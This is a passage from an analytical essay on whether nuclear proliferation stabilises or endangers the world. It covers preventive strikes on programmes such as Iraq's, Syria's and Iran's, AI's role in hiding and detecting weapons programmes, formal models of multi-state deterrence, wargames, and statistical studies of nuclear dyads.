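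Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how regional powers handle this dilemma in *Posturing for Peace?* (2010) and *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). He describes three postures, or combinations of weapons, plans and command arrangements. A state with a catalytic posture uses its weapons mainly to alarm a powerful friend into helping it, as he thinks Israel, South Africa and Pakistan did in their early years. A state that relies on assured retaliation, such as India or China, threatens to answer a nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons. It can keep tight control of them as long as some would survive an attack. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons early against a conventional invasion, as France did in the Cold War and Pakistan has done since 1998.

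Narang finds that asymmetric escalation deters conventional attack better than the other two postures. But it requires a state to have weapons ready to use and to move them to field commanders in a crisis, which increases the risk of theft and unauthorised use. This counts against Waltz's view that the bomb would protect weak states from invasion without making them dangerous to everybody else. If Narang is right, the states that most want this protection have a reason to choose the posture that is hardest to keep safe.

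### Why a rival might attack early

These difficulties arise only if a state acquires weapons. Political scientists usually attribute attacks on states that don't yet have them to a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so the stronger can expect 70 from war and the weaker 10. Both would do better by splitting the prize 75 to 25. Now suppose the weaker country will soon have a nuclear weapon, after which the stronger could expect to keep only 40. The weaker country can promise to respect the old split, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it had the weapon. The stronger country therefore attacks,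 because it expects 70 from war now and only 40 if it waits, even though both would have preferred a deal that lasted.

Inspections offer a way out, because the weaker country can show that it isn't building a bomb instead of promising to behave well once it has one. Yet the stronger country has a commitment problem too. If the weaker gives up its programme, what stops the stronger from attacking anyway, or from demanding more? Ukraine's experience since 2014 makes this hard to dismiss. (Some writers apply the same logic to attacks on a rival's AI projects.)

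### Attacks considered and attacks made

Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States did not attack, partly because of the likely military consequences, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet leaders considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during the border fighting of 1969.

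India planned attacks on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s. Indira Gandhi approved one and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear site, but Washington wasn't interested.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if leaders had authorised it, asked another country for help with it, or argued for it in private. Using statistical tests, they found three factors that made such cases more likely: an earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the programme, and differing foreign-policy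 interests.

Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers have reproduced the figure from the original data. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

They also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann himself reports that India abandoned the Kahuta raid partly because it feared condemnation, and that George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Perhaps the study counts a government as willing to attack once it has seriously considered doing so, even if the likely consequences later lead it to decide against it.

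States have rarely attacked the nuclear sites of a country that already had the bomb, though Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. The rarity of such attacks supports Waltz's belief that a few finished weapons offer a good deal of protection. But the nine current possessors all got through the dangerous years before they had finished weapons, so their record makes those years look safer than they are. Any count of the risks should also include Iraq, Syria and Iran, whose nuclear sites were attacked before they had the bomb.

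### Whether attacks delay a programme

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) identifies only two peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and early 2012, both by Israel. The other attacks happened during wars already under way.

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. France then refused to help Iraq further, which hurt the programme. But according to Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq responded with a much more determined effort to get nuclear weapons, and was on the verge of being able to build them when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Without the raid, Iraq might have reached that point sooner, or it might never have tried so hard. The raid clearly pushed the work out of sight, and American bombing in 1991 missed some sites because planners didn't know they existed.

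Israel bombed the other target, a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, in September 2007. North Korea had helped to build it, and it had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins and doesn't seem to have built another. It had put nearly everything into one building and depended on foreign help to replace it, so a single raid did lasting damage.

Attackers have also targeted scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed those working in nine national programmes.

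### Iran since 2025

Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that anyone would bomb Iran, since it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread out its nuclear facilities, could rebuild them without much foreign help, and probably had some that outsiders didn't know about.

Their first reason had weakened by 2025, because Israel and Iran had fired directly at each other twice in 2024. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war that the United States joined. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in the war that began in February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. But fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement, according to Iran's foreign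 minister, Abbas Araghchi.

Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, estimated that this could make as many as ten bombs (Gulf News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*). Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium is now. The IAEA (2025) announced that November that its inspectors were back at many of the sites the attacks had not hit. But a year later, the only site they had visited recently was the power station at Bushehr, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to other uses (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). It also didn't know the exact location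 of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

Even so, the attacks have probably delayed Iran. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Iran has not tested a weapon, and Araghchi says its policy against building one has not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*. But the attacks had a serious drawback. They destroyed machinery whose location the attackers knew, and inspectors lost track of uranium that Iran could hide in a few vehicles. If Iran still has the uranium, it would need only a fairly small enrichment plant to finish enriching it for a weapon.

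The talks also show that the commitment problem affects both sides. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will get rid of the uranium and never resume enrichment. Araghchi asks what an agreement would be worth if war resumed two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. His deputy says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war has ended permanently, yet inspections might persuade the United States that it doesn't need to attack again.

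The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, warned that the June 2025 strikes could set a precedent for preventive attacks and make American allies more interested in having their own nuclear deterrents. A government that wants a bomb might also conclude from the strikes that it should hide its whole programme from the start.

### Hiding and finding programmes with AI

A government's ability to hide a weapons programme depends partly on technology. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest between hiding programmes and detecting them. They start from Narang's distinction between states that hedge by building up civil technology without deciding on a weapon, states that hide a weapons programme, and states that sprint openly for a bomb. If detection gets worse, hiding becomes more attractive.

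The model scores concealment and detection, starting concealment at 20 and detection at 50. Concealment improves smoothly, because companies develop AI and precision manufacturing for commercial reasons. Its score rises more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the supply of nuclear material. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments tend to act after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance that a secret programme is detected, which never falls below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, or roughly a 0.5 per cent annual chance for each of ten capable states.

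The model was run with concealment improving at three different speeds, and with either ordinary detection or a crash programme to improve detection. In some runs, the rate of attempts also rises once hiding becomes easy, to as much as four times its starting level. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Early doubling time for concealment | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Crash programme, more attempts |
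|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A crash programme works well if concealment improves slowly. If concealment improves fast, the programme does little, and Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

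The paper presents its model as an aid to thinking, and the percentages are not forecasts, because the scores have no natural units and the ceiling and the rate of attempts are guesses. One sensitivity result also looks wrong. The paper says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest cases, but by its formula the chance of escaping notice would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent. The slowest scenario already looks out of date, since it assumes that AI models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. But an AI model that can explain how to design a centrifuge doesn't supply the uranium or the factory, so a single score for concealment may overstate how far AI alone would take a state.

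Better detection would not necessarily make war less likely. If rivals find a programme early, they can respond with inspections and sanctions, but they also have longer to bomb it. If they find it only after the state has finished several weapons, they may decide it is too late to attack, leaving the world with one more possessor. Some of the tools Allison and Herzog describe for finding secret factories, such as daily satellite images analysed with AI, could also help an attacker find missile trucks. If these tools raised k, the chance that an attack destroys any given launcher, from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that at least one of a new possessor's ten launchers would survive would fall from 65 per cent to less than 10.

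## Whether deterrence between two states carries over to many

If several new possessors get through their dangerous early years and build forces that could survive an attack, Waltz's reasoning should apply to any two of them. But his reasoning concerns one attacker and one victim, and most of the evidence for it comes from the rivalry between two superpowers. With many possessors, more pairs of states could fight a nuclear war, and some dangers arise only among three or more states.

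### Counting pairs

A group of n nuclear-armed states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Today's nine form 36, fifteen would form 105, and thirty would form 435. If every pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war would be about 3.5 per cent a year with nine states, 10 per cent with fifteen and 35 per cent with thirty. To keep the overall chance at 3.5 per cent, the risk per pair would have to fall by about two-thirds with fifteen states and by 92 per cent with thirty.

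These totals are misleading because most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel likely to lead to war. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), American tensions with China, Russia and North Korea could realistically lead to a major conventional war between nuclear-armed states. India's disputes with Pakistan and China could also lead to one.

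Suppose six of the 36 pairs carry all the risk, at 0.6 per cent each, for the same total of 3.5 per cent. If 21 more states got the bomb and each brought one serious quarrel with another possessor, there would be 27 dangerous pairs and a total risk of 15 per cent, less than half the earlier figure. But one quarrel each may be too few, since a state without dangerous enemies has little reason to build a bomb. With two each, the total risk would be 25 per cent.

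The count also treats each new pair as a new danger, even though the two states may have been enemies for decades. A Japanese bomb would not create the quarrel between Japan and China. Waltz would expect it to make a war between them less likely, and counting pairs can't disprove this. But with 27 dangerous pairs, the risk in each would have to fall by 78 per cent to keep the total risk where it was.

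Knopf (2002) notes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that political scientists would consider deterrence theory a triumph if deterrence worked in 99.5 per cent of crises between nuclear-armed states. With one crisis a year, that success rate would still give an even chance of nuclear war within about 140 years, and with five a year, within about 28.

### Two formal models

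Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, are more hopeful. They assume that a conflict between a state with nuclear weapons and one without may turn nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear states probably won't, because both fear retaliation. In their model, as the weapons spread, the chance of a conflict turning nuclear first rises, then falls to zero once every state has them.

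This result comes from the number of mixed pairs, in which only one side has the bomb. A region of ten states has nine mixed pairs when one state has the bomb, 25 when five do, nine when nine do, and none when all ten do.

The world is still on the rising part of that curve. With about 195 states and nine possessors, there are 1,674 mixed pairs. With thirty possessors there would be 4,950, and the number would keep rising until about half of all states had the bomb. Applied to the whole world, the model is therefore an argument against any spread that seems at all likely. It works better as an argument for arming the weaker side of a particular rivalry, which is what "selective" means in the title. Marisa (1984) explains in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that this could include helping chosen states with warheads, missiles and command systems.

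The fall to zero also depends on treating "unlikely" as "never". Suppose every pair of states is equally likely to fight, and a conflict between two nuclear states is a quarter as likely to turn nuclear as a conflict in a mixed pair. If all ten states in the region have the bomb, the 45 pairs are together about as dangerous as 11 mixed pairs. If only one state has it, there are just nine mixed pairs, so the region is safer. Universal possession is safer than a single possessor only if a conflict between two nuclear states is less than a fifth as likely to turn nuclear as one in a mixed pair. In a region of thirty states, it has to be less than a fifteenth as likely.

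Bueno de Mesquita and Riker think the evidence supports their assumption, and the only wartime use of the bomb was against a country without one. But since 1945 nuclear states have fought many wars against states without the bomb, including in Vietnam and Ukraine, and have never used it. The most frightening crisis, over Cuba, was between two nuclear states. The model also leaves out accidents and considers only two states at a time.

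The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito consider states other than the two rivals in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), which treats deliberate war separately from accidental war. According to Marisa's summary, they expect deliberate war to become less likely because an attacker can't be sure how each additional possessor would react, and because even a victorious attacker would end up weaker than the possessors that had stayed out. They accept that the first few new possessors might make pre-emptive strikes more likely, but expect the risk of deliberate war to become insignificant as the number grows.

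Sagan warned, however, that accidents become more likely as more states have nuclear weapons. Suppose each of nine possessors has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of deliberately starting a nuclear war, and that this chance falls with the square of the number of possessors, to 0.009 per cent each when there are thirty. The table adds the risk of accident at two rates.

| Chance of nuclear war per year | 9 possessors | 15 | 30 |
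|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.90% | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| Total, if each has a 0.02% chance of accident | 1.08% | 0.84% | 0.87% |
| Total, if each has a 0.1% chance of accident | 1.80% | 2.04% | 3.27% |

Deliberate war becomes much rarer in both cases, but with the higher accident rate the total risk rises by about 80 per cent.

The assumption about deliberate war is also generous. If each of thirty possessors were half as likely to start a war as each of the nine had been, the total would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how much more cautious each state becomes, and Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, concluded that most models in economics and political science can't supply that number. They advised caution about the whole formal debate and thought accidents and other unintended actions were probably the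 main danger.

Deliberate and accidental war may not be sharply distinct. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models states that choose whether to fight a conventional war, but the longer the war lasts, the more likely it is to turn nuclear by accident. In the model, this risk makes conventional wars rarer, but those that happen may be more aggressive, since both sides have a reason to finish quickly.

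### What a third state changes

Two rivals can settle at equal forces, but three can't if each wants to match the other two combined. If each has 1,000 warheads, each is 1,000 short of that goal, and if all three double their forces, the shortfall grows to 2,000.

In *Defense Dossier*, a magazine of the American Foreign Policy Council, a conservative think tank, Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues (2026) describe the United States as facing a problem of this kind. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, counts 4,600 Russian warheads and more than 600 Chinese ones. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,500 by 2035, which he thinks is too low. He expects Russia, China and North Korea together to have at least 6,400 by then, against an American stockpile of about 3,700. He wants to put stored warheads back on existing missiles and bombers, which could roughly double the deployed strategic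 force within a few years. In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal of 2050*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, Peters (2025) proposes about 4,625 deployed weapons, more than two and a half times the present number. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Cancian (2025) is sceptical of this "growing chorus" and notes that acquisition alone for the modernisation already under way will cost more than $540 billion.

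Whether the United States needs more weapons depends on what it plans to do with them. If it plans only to retaliate against cities, and 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter Russia and another 200 to deter China, it needs 400, so that a war with one would not leave it defenceless against the other. These numbers don't change when China builds more silos. But American planners target enemy nuclear forces, command posts and armies, and Schneider says that every administration has rejected a small force aimed at cities. Each new Chinese silo is therefore another target. If the United States adds warheads to cover it, Russia can't be sure which country they are for. China's growing arsenal similarly worries India, whose own growing arsenal worries Pakistan. USIP's *On the Urgent Need for a New Strategy for Stability* (2025) says that Russia and China have both resisted opportunities to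 negotiate.

A small force may be enough against either of two enemies alone but not against both together. Suppose each enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, independently of the other. If they attack together, the chance rises to 99 per cent, the same increase that better detection might bring.

Intriligator and Brito's second reason for optimism also implies a danger. If a nuclear war leaves the bystanders relatively stronger, a bystander might want its rivals to fight one. It could try to provoke what strategists call a catalytic war, perhaps by setting off a bomb and letting one rival blame the other.

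The victim of a nuclear attack might not know who was responsible. Satellites can see where a missile took off from land, but a missile from a submarine or a bomb in a ship is harder to trace. Groups without territory could exploit the same uncertainty. If thirty states had nuclear weapons, a victim among them would have 29 suspects. This may not tempt an attacker much, because even a victim that chose its target at random would hit the right country about 3 per cent of the time, and by Waltz's argument a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Innocent countries have more to fear, because in a crisis the victim would probably suspect whichever rival it was already confronting. That rival, expecting the blame, would have a reason to strike first.

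Alliances can also draw states into conflicts that aren't their own. Waltz thought the superpowers were strong enough to stay out of their allies' fights. Cimbala (2017) replies in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that Israel and Egypt pulled both superpowers into a dangerous crisis in 1973. The superpowers didn't go to war, so the case only partly contradicts Waltz. But Cimbala also points out that realists, Waltz's own school, think a world of several great powers is more prone to war than a world of two.

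Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, compares the present with 1914, when Europe's governments had made secret promises to one another and planned their mobilisations. The comparison is imperfect because those governments thought they might win. But a chain of promises is still dangerous, because each government expects somebody else to back down before it has to keep its own promise.

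### Protection and the next possessors

Extended deterrence depends on an American promise to risk Washington for Berlin or Tokyo. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, describes how the United States tried to make this promise believable by stationing troops in allied countries as a trip-wire, so that an invasion would kill Americans and make it hard for the United States to stay out. It also fought in places that mattered less to it, including Vietnam, partly to show resolve. McCallion thinks that was a mistake, because the Soviet Union did not conclude from the American defeat there that the United States would abandon West Berlin.

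Waltz's reasoning implies that America's promise to retaliate on behalf of its allies needn't be very believable to deter an attack, but the allies want more certainty. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, reckoned that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. So an ally may build its own bomb even while the American promise still deters an attack.

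The promise has also given Washington leverage. In 1976, under American pressure, South Korea put off buying a plant that could have supplied plutonium for bombs. Sokolski thinks this leverage is weakening, and says that officials in six countries are openly discussing nuclear weapons. Some of the reports he cites are much stronger than others.

| Country | Main threats | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
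| South Korea | North Korea | Donald Trump's return to office revived a debate about a national bomb |
| Japan | China, North Korea | An official reportedly said in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons |
| Poland | Russia | The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in March 2026 that Poland wants as much nuclear autonomy as possible |
| Germany | Russia | Public debate in 2025 |
| Turkey | Iran, regional rivals | The foreign minister warned in February 2026 of an arms race if Iran gets the bomb |
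| Saudi Arabia | Iran | A security guarantee from Pakistan, and a proposed civil nuclear deal from which Washington was removing restrictions in February 2026 |

None of this shows a government building a weapon. The Turkish minister's warning is about what might follow an Iranian bomb, and the American deal with Saudi Arabia is for civil nuclear power. But one decision could lead to others. Sokolski suggests that the United Arab Emirates might follow Saudi Arabia if Iran got the bomb, and some Israelis worry about Egypt. Thirty years after his work with Brito had given optimists some encouragement, Intriligator (2011), in *Peace Science and Peace Economics Can Help Win the Fight against Nuclear Proliferation*, called such chains a "dangerous development" and wanted researchers to help prevent them.

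If all six built the bomb, there would be fifteen possessors and 69 new pairs. Most pairs, such as Poland and Japan, would be harmless. The dangerous ones would include Poland and Russia, Japan and China, and the two Koreas. The United States has already promised to defend its ally in each of these pairs, so a war between them could turn nuclear today. National bombs would mainly change who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A Polish threat to use them in Poland's defence would be easier to believe than an American one, which would strengthen deterrence. But Poland could then start a nuclear war that the United States didn't want and might be unable to stay out of. Poland would also have to build its force within easy reach of Russian missiles.

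McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, an institute that wants the United States to do less abroad, would accept some of this risk. He argues that the main allies could now defend themselves, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that Washington should give up commitments it doesn't need. Sokolski wants to strengthen the guarantees instead. He favours a RAND Corporation proposal under which allies would pay to refurbish old American warheads. The warheads would stay in the United States and move to storage sites in the allied countries only in case of war. This would reassure allies without giving more countries their own nuclear weapons. It would also give an enemy a strong reason to attack before the warheads arrived, or to hit the storage sites soon afterwards. Sokolski notes that the United States withdrew most of its weapons from allied soil once it had accurate long-range missiles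 and bombers and the weapons based there were becoming vulnerable to a first strike.

### Playing out a crowded region

The Heritage Foundation has staged two table-top exercises in which experts played the governments of a region where many states have nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Games* (Spring, 2008) describes the first, held between November 2004 and January 2005. Seven players represented countries resembling the two Koreas, China, Japan, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. Each had a gun representing its missiles, with 200 shots for Russia and the United States and 15 for everyone else. Players could draw, aim, fire, disarm or hide the hand that held the gun, and between rounds they could send one another a limited number of private messages.

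The players played the game four times, changing only who was allowed a bullet-proof vest, which represented missile defences. With no vests, the game ended in a shooting war. When only the American player had one, another war killed all the other players and badly wounded the American. There was no war when the American gave vests to selected allies, or when the American and selected others all had them.

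The players found alliances especially hard to manage. Seven states can divide into two opposing camps in 63 ways, while two states can do so in only one. According to a Daily Signal reply to Waltz's article on Iran, efforts to deter North Korea could weaken efforts to deter China from attacking Taiwan. When a senior ally tried to restrain a junior one, the other side could read this as an invitation to attack the junior ally. Spring also found that allies with their own bombs relied less on the superpower and were more willing to look for other partners.

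The second exercise, in 2009, had players resembling the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and three other countries. *What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START* (Spring and Brookes, 2010) reports that play ended in nuclear war when the United States disarmed and gave up missile defences, and led to an arms race when it relied on offensive weapons alone. When it combined nuclear weapons with missile defences, the players cut their arsenals and nobody fought.

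The Heritage Foundation has long supported missile defence, and it used these results to argue against ratifying New START. It designed the first exercise to test the idea that defences don't cause instability, and the game manager could forbid moves that disrupted the test. Its *Nuclear Games II* (2010), the full study of the second exercise, is part of a series on missile defence that it commissioned. There were also very few games. If defences made no difference and two of the first four games were bound to end in war, there would be a one-in-six chance that those two were the games in which the allies had no defences.

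The observations about alliances are more useful, since Heritage had less reason to want them. But neither exercise included a version in which only two or three players had nuclear weapons. The Daily Signal cites the wars as evidence that the spread of nuclear weapons can be destabilising, yet without that comparison nobody can tell whether the same players would have fought less if fewer of them had been nuclear-armed.

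## What statistical studies of war show

Political scientists have used statistics to compare how states with and without nuclear weapons have quarrelled since 1945. This is close to the comparison between many possessors and few that Heritage's games lacked. The studies usually look at pairs of states, called dyads, and count each pair in each year as one observation. India and Pakistan in 1999 are one observation, and the same pair in 2000 is another.

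For each observation, researchers record whether both states, one or neither had nuclear weapons. They also record whether the two states had a militarised dispute, in which one threatened, displayed or used force against the other, and whether they fought a war, usually defined as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They then use regression to estimate how much having nuclear weapons changes the odds of a dispute and of a war, holding other influences constant.

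Statistical studies of war usually control for distance, relative power, type of government, alliances and trade. *The Kantian Peace*, which uses data from 1885 to 1992, found fewer disputes between democracies, between trading partners and between members of the same international organisations. Distance and a large imbalance of power also made disputes less likely. A study that left out distance could wrongly attribute the peace between distant nuclear states, such as France and Pakistan, to their weapons.

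According to *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, this design gives 1,836,630 observations for 200 years of history if each pair of states appears twice a year, once with each state as the possible attacker. But few of those observations involve two states with catastrophic weapons, as Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) found in *No paradox here?* when they sorted the years from 1954 to 2010. They scored conflict by the seriousness of any dispute and the number of deaths, and gave a year without a dispute 0.

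| Who has the bomb | Pairs | Observations | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

(There are more than today's 36 pairs in the last row, presumably because South Africa had the bomb for part of the period.)

Pairs of possessors look by far the most prone to conflict, but 25 of the 44 had no conflict at all. If each pair's average score is multiplied by its number of years, five pairs account for about 85 per cent of the total. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of the total, but only 2 per cent of the observations. Statistical findings about how possessors treat one another therefore mostly reflect a handful of relationships.

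### Rauchhaus and the missing wars

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tested Waltz's claim on pairs of states from around the world. He used generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for the fact that a pair's behaviour is similar from one year to the next. He examined wars separately from lesser disputes, so he could also test the stability-instability paradox.

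He found that when both states had nuclear weapons, they were much less likely to go to war but took more risks in low-level disputes. When only one had them, both disputes and wars were more likely than when neither did. If that is right, a rivalry becomes more dangerous when the first state gets nuclear weapons, and a large war becomes less likely once the second state has them too, much as Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had assumed.

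Rauchhaus estimated a startlingly large effect. Steward (2017) reports in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* that, according to Rauchhaus's 95 per cent confidence interval, pairs of states without the bomb were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both had it. Even at the lower figure, a rivalry with a 1 per cent yearly chance of war would have a yearly chance of about one in 89 million once both sides had the bomb.

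Bell and Miller (2013; full paper in print 2015) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code and concluded that a computational error had overstated the effect by a factor of several million. The underlying problem is what statisticians call separation. A regression looks for the effect that makes the observed data most probable. If a category contains no wars, lowering the estimated risk always makes the data slightly more probable, so no estimate above zero is the best one. The computer stops at some tiny number that depends on its settings and has no historical meaning.

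The significance of an absence of wars depends on how often the states would fight without nuclear weapons. If an average pair of states fights once in 5,000 years, which is a plausible figure, we would expect about 0.2 wars in 1,115 yearly observations even if nuclear weapons had no effect, and an 80 per cent chance of seeing none. If serious rivals fight once in 200 years, we would expect 5.6 wars, and the chance of none would be only 0.4 per cent. But most pairs of nuclear-armed states aren't serious rivals. The five pairs that are supply only 193 observations, in which we would expect about one war at the higher rate.

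### One small war

The number of wars on record is also one, if the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 counts. Sources disagree about whether it killed 1,000 people, and Steward puts the difference at only about 100 battlefield deaths.

Bell and Miller used Firth regression, which penalises extreme estimates and so gives a finite answer even when a category has no wars. In the simplest case, this is equivalent to adding half a war and half a peaceful year to each category. Steward gives their results as the odds of war for a pair of states without the bomb divided by the odds for a pair that both have it, so a number above 1 supports Waltz's argument.

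| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil not counted as a war | 1.606 | 0.088 to 30.079 |
| Kargil counted as a war | 0.471 | 0.077 to 2.985 |

Pairs of nuclear-armed states seem less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states if the Kargil War is excluded, but about twice as likely if it is included. Neither result is statistically significant. The confidence interval for the estimate without Kargil ranges from a thirtyfold reduction in the odds of war to an elevenfold increase.

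Bell and Miller conclude that the spread of the weapons is neither as dangerous nor as stabilising as many theorists have suggested. That conclusion is stronger than their results justify, because with so few wars their method can't detect even a large effect in either direction.

India and Pakistan fought three wars before either had a usable bomb, in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. That is about one every 14 years up to 1990, the year researchers usually give for Pakistan's bomb. At the same rate, we would expect 2.5 wars from 1990 to 2025, and there would still be a 29 per cent chance of one or none. Many of the datasets also stop too early to cover recent events. Sood (2026) lists further crises between the two countries in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, and the last three came after Bailo and Goldsmith's data end.

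Studies of who wins nuclear crises have the same problem. Higgins finds in *Survivability Not Superiority* that conclusions about the value of a larger arsenal depend heavily on how researchers code events and which statistical model they choose. A secure second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than a larger arsenal was. That fits Waltz's view that warheads beyond the number needed for deterrence add little, though Higgins warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a small dataset.

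### Smaller conflicts

Disputes are much more common than wars, so researchers should be able to say more about the stability-instability paradox, but they still disagree about it. Bell and Miller found little sign of it once they accounted for how often each pair of countries had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, would probably have had more disputes than most pairs even without nuclear weapons.

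Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between pairs of states when only one had nuclear weapons, mostly against states the nuclear power had not fought before. They think a state with nuclear weapons takes an interest in more places and so makes new enemies. On that reasoning, a nuclear Iran would be more likely to start quarrels with states in the region that it had previously left alone than to attack Israel or Saudi Arabia.

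By contrast, Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than other states to start disputes and less likely to be involved in them, whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, the paper that this piece summarises, argues that Bell and Miller's result depends on pooling all pairs of states in one model, which assumes that pairs differ only in the ways the researcher has measured. If the United States has many disputes for reasons missing from the data, those disputes may appear in the model as an effect of its nuclear weapons.

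Rauchhaus found that a lone possessor of nuclear weapons has more disputes and wars, Bell and Miller found more minor conflicts with new opponents, and Suh found fewer disputes. They disagree largely because they chose different pairs of states to compare and compared them differently. Suh's objection to pooling such different pairs of states seems right, since the peace between Botswana and Costa Rica does not show what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb.

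Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid this problem with a method called synthetic control. For each of three rivalries, they built an artificial twin, a weighted mixture of other pairs whose conflicts before the relevant date followed a similar pattern. They drew each mixture from 17 to 27 pairs, matched on 21 geographic, military, political and economic indicators. If the real pair then had more conflict than its twin, they attributed the difference to both sides having nuclear weapons.

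India and Pakistan had more conflict than their twin, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not have more conflict than theirs after 1988, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006. Bailo and Goldsmith had expected the Chinese and Indian result because neither side cared enough about the disputed border to run large risks for it. They had expected North Korea, which was weak but determined, to behave more like Pakistan. But their data covered only four years after North Korea's first test, and a twin is reliable only if the pairs in the mixture resemble the pair being studied. Few other pairs resemble North Korea and the United States.

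Studies of direct disputes may also find so little because nuclear-armed states fight without confronting each other openly, for instance by backing opposite sides in another country's war. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of this indirect conflict and found it significantly more likely between two states with nuclear weapons. If so, some of the violence moves to other countries, whose people gain nothing from the restraint between the nuclear-armed states. But two rivals with worldwide interests have more chances to back opposite sides than most pairs of states do, and they might have done so even without nuclear weapons.

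### New possessors and experienced ones

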